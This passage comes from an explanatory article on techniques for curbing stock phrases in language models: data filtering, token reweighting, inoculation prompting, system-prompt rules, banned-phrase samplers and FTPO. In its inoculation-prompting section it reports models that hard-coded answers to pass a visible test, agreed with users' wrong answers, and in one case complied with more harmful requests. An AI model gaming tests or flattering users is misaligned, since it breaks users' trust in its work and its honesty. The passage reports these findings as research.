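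An opening phrase can be uncommon in the demonstration data and still be common in the model's replies. If "Certainly!" starts only 10% of the demonstrations but is still the most common opening, the decoding method can make it far more frequent in the replies, so the developer has to check the replies as well as the data.

Fixing the data also doesn't remove other sources of the habit. Deleting Tülu 3's closing line from the data worked because the base model never used it, but Olmo's "Okay" still affected reasoning even after removal. Some repetition is deliberate, as in LIMA, so a filter that removed all repetition could make a model worse.

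### Giving boilerplate less weight

A developer can also keep the examples unchanged and weight their tokens differently in training. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with examples of tool use, in which each reply explains a thought, names a tool and lists its inputs. The paper classifies field labels and linking phrases such as "Based on the user's request" as boilerplate, and anything specific to the task as reasoning.

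Their test relies on the fact that boilerplate fits almost any prompt:

1. Take 1% of the examples and shuffle which reply belongs to which prompt.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs.
3. Compare each token's loss in the original data before and after this tuning. If the loss has risen, the token counts as reasoning. Otherwise it counts as boilerplate.

The copy can still learn the labels and linking phrases, but the mismatched prompts don't help it predict the task-specific words. In one reply about finding smartphones, the test classified "I should call" as boilerplate. It classified the "smart_phones" part of the tool's name as reasoning but the "amazon_api_v2" part as boilerplate, probably because many tool names contain the latter.

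Training then minimises a weighted sum of the boilerplate loss and the reasoning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\omega_b\mathcal{L}_b+\omega_r\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \omega_r=\frac{e^{\mathcal{L}_r/\tau}}{e^{\mathcal{L}_b/\tau}+e^{\mathcal{L}_r/\tau}},\qquad \omega_b=1-\omega_r$$

The part with the higher loss gets more weight, and a smaller τ increases the difference between the weights. As the losses get closer to each other, the weights do too. For example, if the losses are 0.2 for boilerplate and 1.2 for reasoning, and τ is 1, reasoning gets a weight of 0.73 and boilerplate gets 0.27.

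The table shows average scores on four tool-use benchmarks. The last two methods found formatting by searching for fixed text patterns, without the shuffling test.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Shuffling test, adaptive weights | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| Shuffling test, fixed weights | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Pattern search, adaptive weights | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Pattern search, fixed weights | 44.5 | 49.3 |

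Much of the improvement came from one benchmark, Nexus, where scores rose from 14.0 to 27.8 and from 19.5 to 32.0. On the other three, the average gain was 4.5 points for Llama 3 and 2.0 for Llama 3.1. Both pattern searches did worse than ordinary SFT, so reweighting can lower scores if it separates the tokens badly.

The method also does little to reduce unwanted phrasing. The boilerplate loss ended up about as low as with ordinary SFT, so the models presumably still learned the phrases. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail when boilerplate varies a lot between examples. It could also mislabel a stock refusal as boilerplate. If many replies contained "I can't assist with that", the phrase would stay predictable after shuffling, so training might give less weight to the words that express the decision to refuse.

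In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with maths problems that a model already solved correctly. They replaced each token of the solution with the model's second choice, then its third, and let the model finish from there each time. If both replacements led to a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. They then trained the model only on the critical tokens, which made up less than 12% of the total.

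This method gave all five models tested higher average accuracy on eleven maths benchmarks than ordinary SFT did. The average rose from 52.8% to 59.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Where "calculate" and "determine" both lead to the right answer, the method doesn't train the model to prefer either. It should therefore avoid teaching an opener that doesn't affect the answer, though it wouldn't remove one the model already uses. It needs answers that a program can check, and finding the critical tokens requires generating many extra solutions.

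In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) show that such methods can easily damage a useful layout. They put tags around the reasoning and the final answer in each example. When they trained models only on the answer, accuracy rose for most models, but the models often left out or misused the tags. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B produced the right layout 59.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% after training on the whole reply.

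Their remedy was to train on whole replies first and then on the answers alone. On a score weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for layout, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.844 across four datasets, up from 0.767 with ordinary SFT. About four-fifths of that gain came from a single maths dataset. The first stage trains the model on every token, so it would still learn any stock phrases in the reasoning.

### Asking for the habit during training

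Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the replies or the loss. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the flawed replies, and then uses the model without that instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings.

Adding an instruction to begin with "Certainly!" to training examples that already do so might reduce the model's use of the word elsewhere, for two plausible reasons. First, if the instruction raises the word's probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 nats to 0.1 before any training, so the example pushes the model much less toward using the word in general. Second, the model may learn to link the word to the instruction, and so leave it out when the instruction is absent.

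Of the four settings, the one using restaurant reviews was closest to the shortcuts in earlier examples. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. Wichers and colleagues reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The best inoculation prompt, which described the pattern, recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the flawed data. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food, worked much less well.

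In the coding setting, every training reply passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. A model trained on these replies with ordinary prompts learned to do the same. When the training prompts instead asked for code that would pass only that test, the model hard-coded answers less often and wrote more correct solutions. Two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better than it had been before training, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. In the fourth setting, four of five prompts that asked for rude replies made a model trained on toxic Reddit comments less hostile.

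In the remaining setting, a maths task, each user proposed a correct answer, and each training reply praised the user before working through the problem. Because the user was always right, the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but mostly didn't reduce its agreement with wrong answers. Reducing that agreement required a prompt indicating that the user's answer was correct. A developer who used this method only to remove phrases like "Excellent work!" could therefore end up with a model that praises users less but agrees with their wrong answers just as readily.

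Small changes in wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that bring out the behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they checked, prompts that did this more strongly also tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it, so making the replies less surprising can't be the whole explanation.

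The method has several other limits:

- The developer has to know about the habit in advance and be able to describe it.
- Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied with more harmful requests in general.
- In early tests in two of the settings, protection seemed to weaken with longer training.
- Using the prompts on data without the fault did no significant harm to the main tasks, but in the Reddit setting it made the model worse at following instructions.

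Related experiments on "window shifting" varied the gap between the instruction and the replies by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 500 replies of a chosen length, with instructions that asked for longer or shorter ones. The trained model wrote less when the instruction had asked for longer replies than those in the training data, and more when it had asked for shorter ones. When the training replies were a quarter as long as the instruction would normally produce, the model's replies became about half as long on average.

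Training on short replies paired with instructions to write very long ones made the model less responsive to instructions about length. The spread in reply length across different instructions, divided by the average length, fell from 0.81 to 0.29. After training on the same replies with no added instruction, it was 0.89. The mismatched instructions also didn't help the model write shorter replies on request. Its shortest replies were 19.0% shorter than the original model's, compared with 20.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a coding test, the choice of instruction made almost no difference to how often the trained model cheated.

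### System prompts and added context

A developer who can't retrain a model can tell it which phrases to avoid. Anthropic told Claude to avoid "Certainly", and Hackaday's *All System Prompts for Anthropic's Claude Revealed* (2024) describes a wider instruction to avoid flattering filler at the start of replies. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an AI-generated analysis whose publisher had not verified most of its findings, reports that the Claude 4 prompts banned opening with praise for the user's question. It also reports that Anthropic dropped this ban from Sonnet's prompt in September 2025 and from Opus's in November. In early 2026, Sonnet 4.6's prompt included an instruction to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly".

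Anthropic may have removed a rule because later training made it unnecessary, or because it never worked well. According to the company's *System prompts* page, the one version it publishes for current models applies only to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the updates don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products. A habit that a system prompt suppresses in the app may therefore return in those products.

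A one-line instruction can still greatly reduce an unwanted pattern. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied epanorthosis, a rhetorical self-correction in which a writer rejects one description in favour of a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia generated 72 Italian texts with three Claude models, half of them with a one-line instruction to avoid the pattern. With the instruction, its rate per 10,000 words fell from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. It also fell from 32.3 to 16.8 in promotional text, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

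Boggia points out that these average rates are close to those in human writing, about 14 for speeches and 12 for essays, but none of the three models was individually close to the human rate. The two larger models stopped using the pattern altogether, while the smaller one, Haiku, still used it far more than people do.

The human rates are also uncertain. When Boggia checked a simple version of the Italian detector against hand-labelled text, only 17% of its matches in human writing were real uses of the pattern, compared with 82% in model writing. If the human figures have the same error rate, only about two of the 12 matches per 10,000 words in essays are real, although the detector also misses some uses. A developer who aimed for 12 matches might therefore leave the model using the pattern too often.

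Added context can suppress a habit even when it doesn't mention the habit, as it did with Tülu 3's wrong denials. Murray and colleagues found that these became rarer as the added text got longer. The model made them less often with ten examples of wrong denials in its context than with one example of a correct answer, so the length of the context seems to matter as well as its content.

This makes it harder to explain why Anthropic's system prompts reduced failures in Claude models. The rules in the prompts may have helped, or the extra text alone may have been enough. Comparing the real prompts with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these explanations. In either case, some failures remained, and the habit is still in the model and can reappear when the context changes. Added text can also affect unrelated tasks, as Batorski and colleagues found with their irrelevant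 instructions.

### Blocking phrases as the model writes

Software can also block a phrase directly. The crudest method bans the token that starts it, but that token may start many other words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, describe a more selective method. Their sampler waits until the whole banned phrase appears, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

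$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times10^{-10s}$$

The strength *s* runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler excludes words less than a tenth as likely as the top choice, so "Mural" is still excluded and the sampler can still choose "Tapestry". With *s* at 0.4, the sampler blocked about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the user asked for them.

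With a complete ban, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma 3 12B's stories, and a judge model rated the writing slightly higher than before. Banning the first tokens of 8,000 phrases instead lowered the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100. But the time the sampler spends going back and rewriting reduced the amount of text a server could produce by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since most users would need much shorter lists. A banned opener should also take relatively little time to replace, because the sampler discards only a few tokens.

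The sampler can block only the phrases on its list, so if a developer bans "Certainly!", the model may produce "Absolutely!" instead. A ban can also affect the rest of the answer, as it would with Olmo's "Okay", so a developer should compare accuracy with and without an opener before banning it.

Boggia tried two other methods that leave the model unchanged, again in Italian. Generating six replies and keeping the one with the fewest self-corrections lowered their rate from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Asking for a rewrite of the finished text lowered it to zero. Both methods require generating extra text, and the test used only two prompts for each kind of text. Boggia did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

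### Training the ban into the model

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues used the sampler's corrections as training data. Each example stops just before a banned phrase and pairs the token that would start it with several acceptable alternatives. Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, and penalises changes to other tokens' scores.

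The table compares FTPO with DPO for Gemma 3 12B. Language models judged both kinds of writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% |
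| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% |

FTPO did less damage than DPO, but with 2,000 banned phrases, the model still lost about three points on MMLU and nearly four on long stories. The safeguards were essential. In a separate test without the margin, training eliminated 98% of banned phrases but cut writing quality to 19.6. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and the share of phrases removed fell to 66%.

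Paech and colleagues listed words and phrases that appeared far more often in models' writing than in Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. The name "Elara", for example, was about 85,500 times as common in Gemma's stories as in ordinary human text. Such a list suits fiction but may not suit a technical assistant. The researchers also warn that automatically generated lists could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and they recommend that a person review them.

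Boggia used SFT to train a small LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 797 plainly worded Italian replies. The rate of self-corrections fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. An earlier attempt with DPO on 570 pairs had raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9. Paech and colleagues reduced banned phrases with DPO, so Boggia's attempt probably failed because of the small dataset or the settings.

Because the adapter is separate from the model, a developer can change its strength without further training. Boggia measured the rate per 10,000 words at five strengths:

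| Adapter strength | Speeches | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

No single setting suited every kind of text. A strength of 0.75 brought the pattern close to the measured human rate in essays but removed it entirely from speeches. At 0.25, the pattern became more common in promotional text. Each figure comes from only 12 texts, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

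A general ban could also make some replies less natural. In a small English comparison, Claude models used the pattern about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. People often use self-correction to qualify a claim, and a model trained never to use it might also lose that way of qualifying claims.
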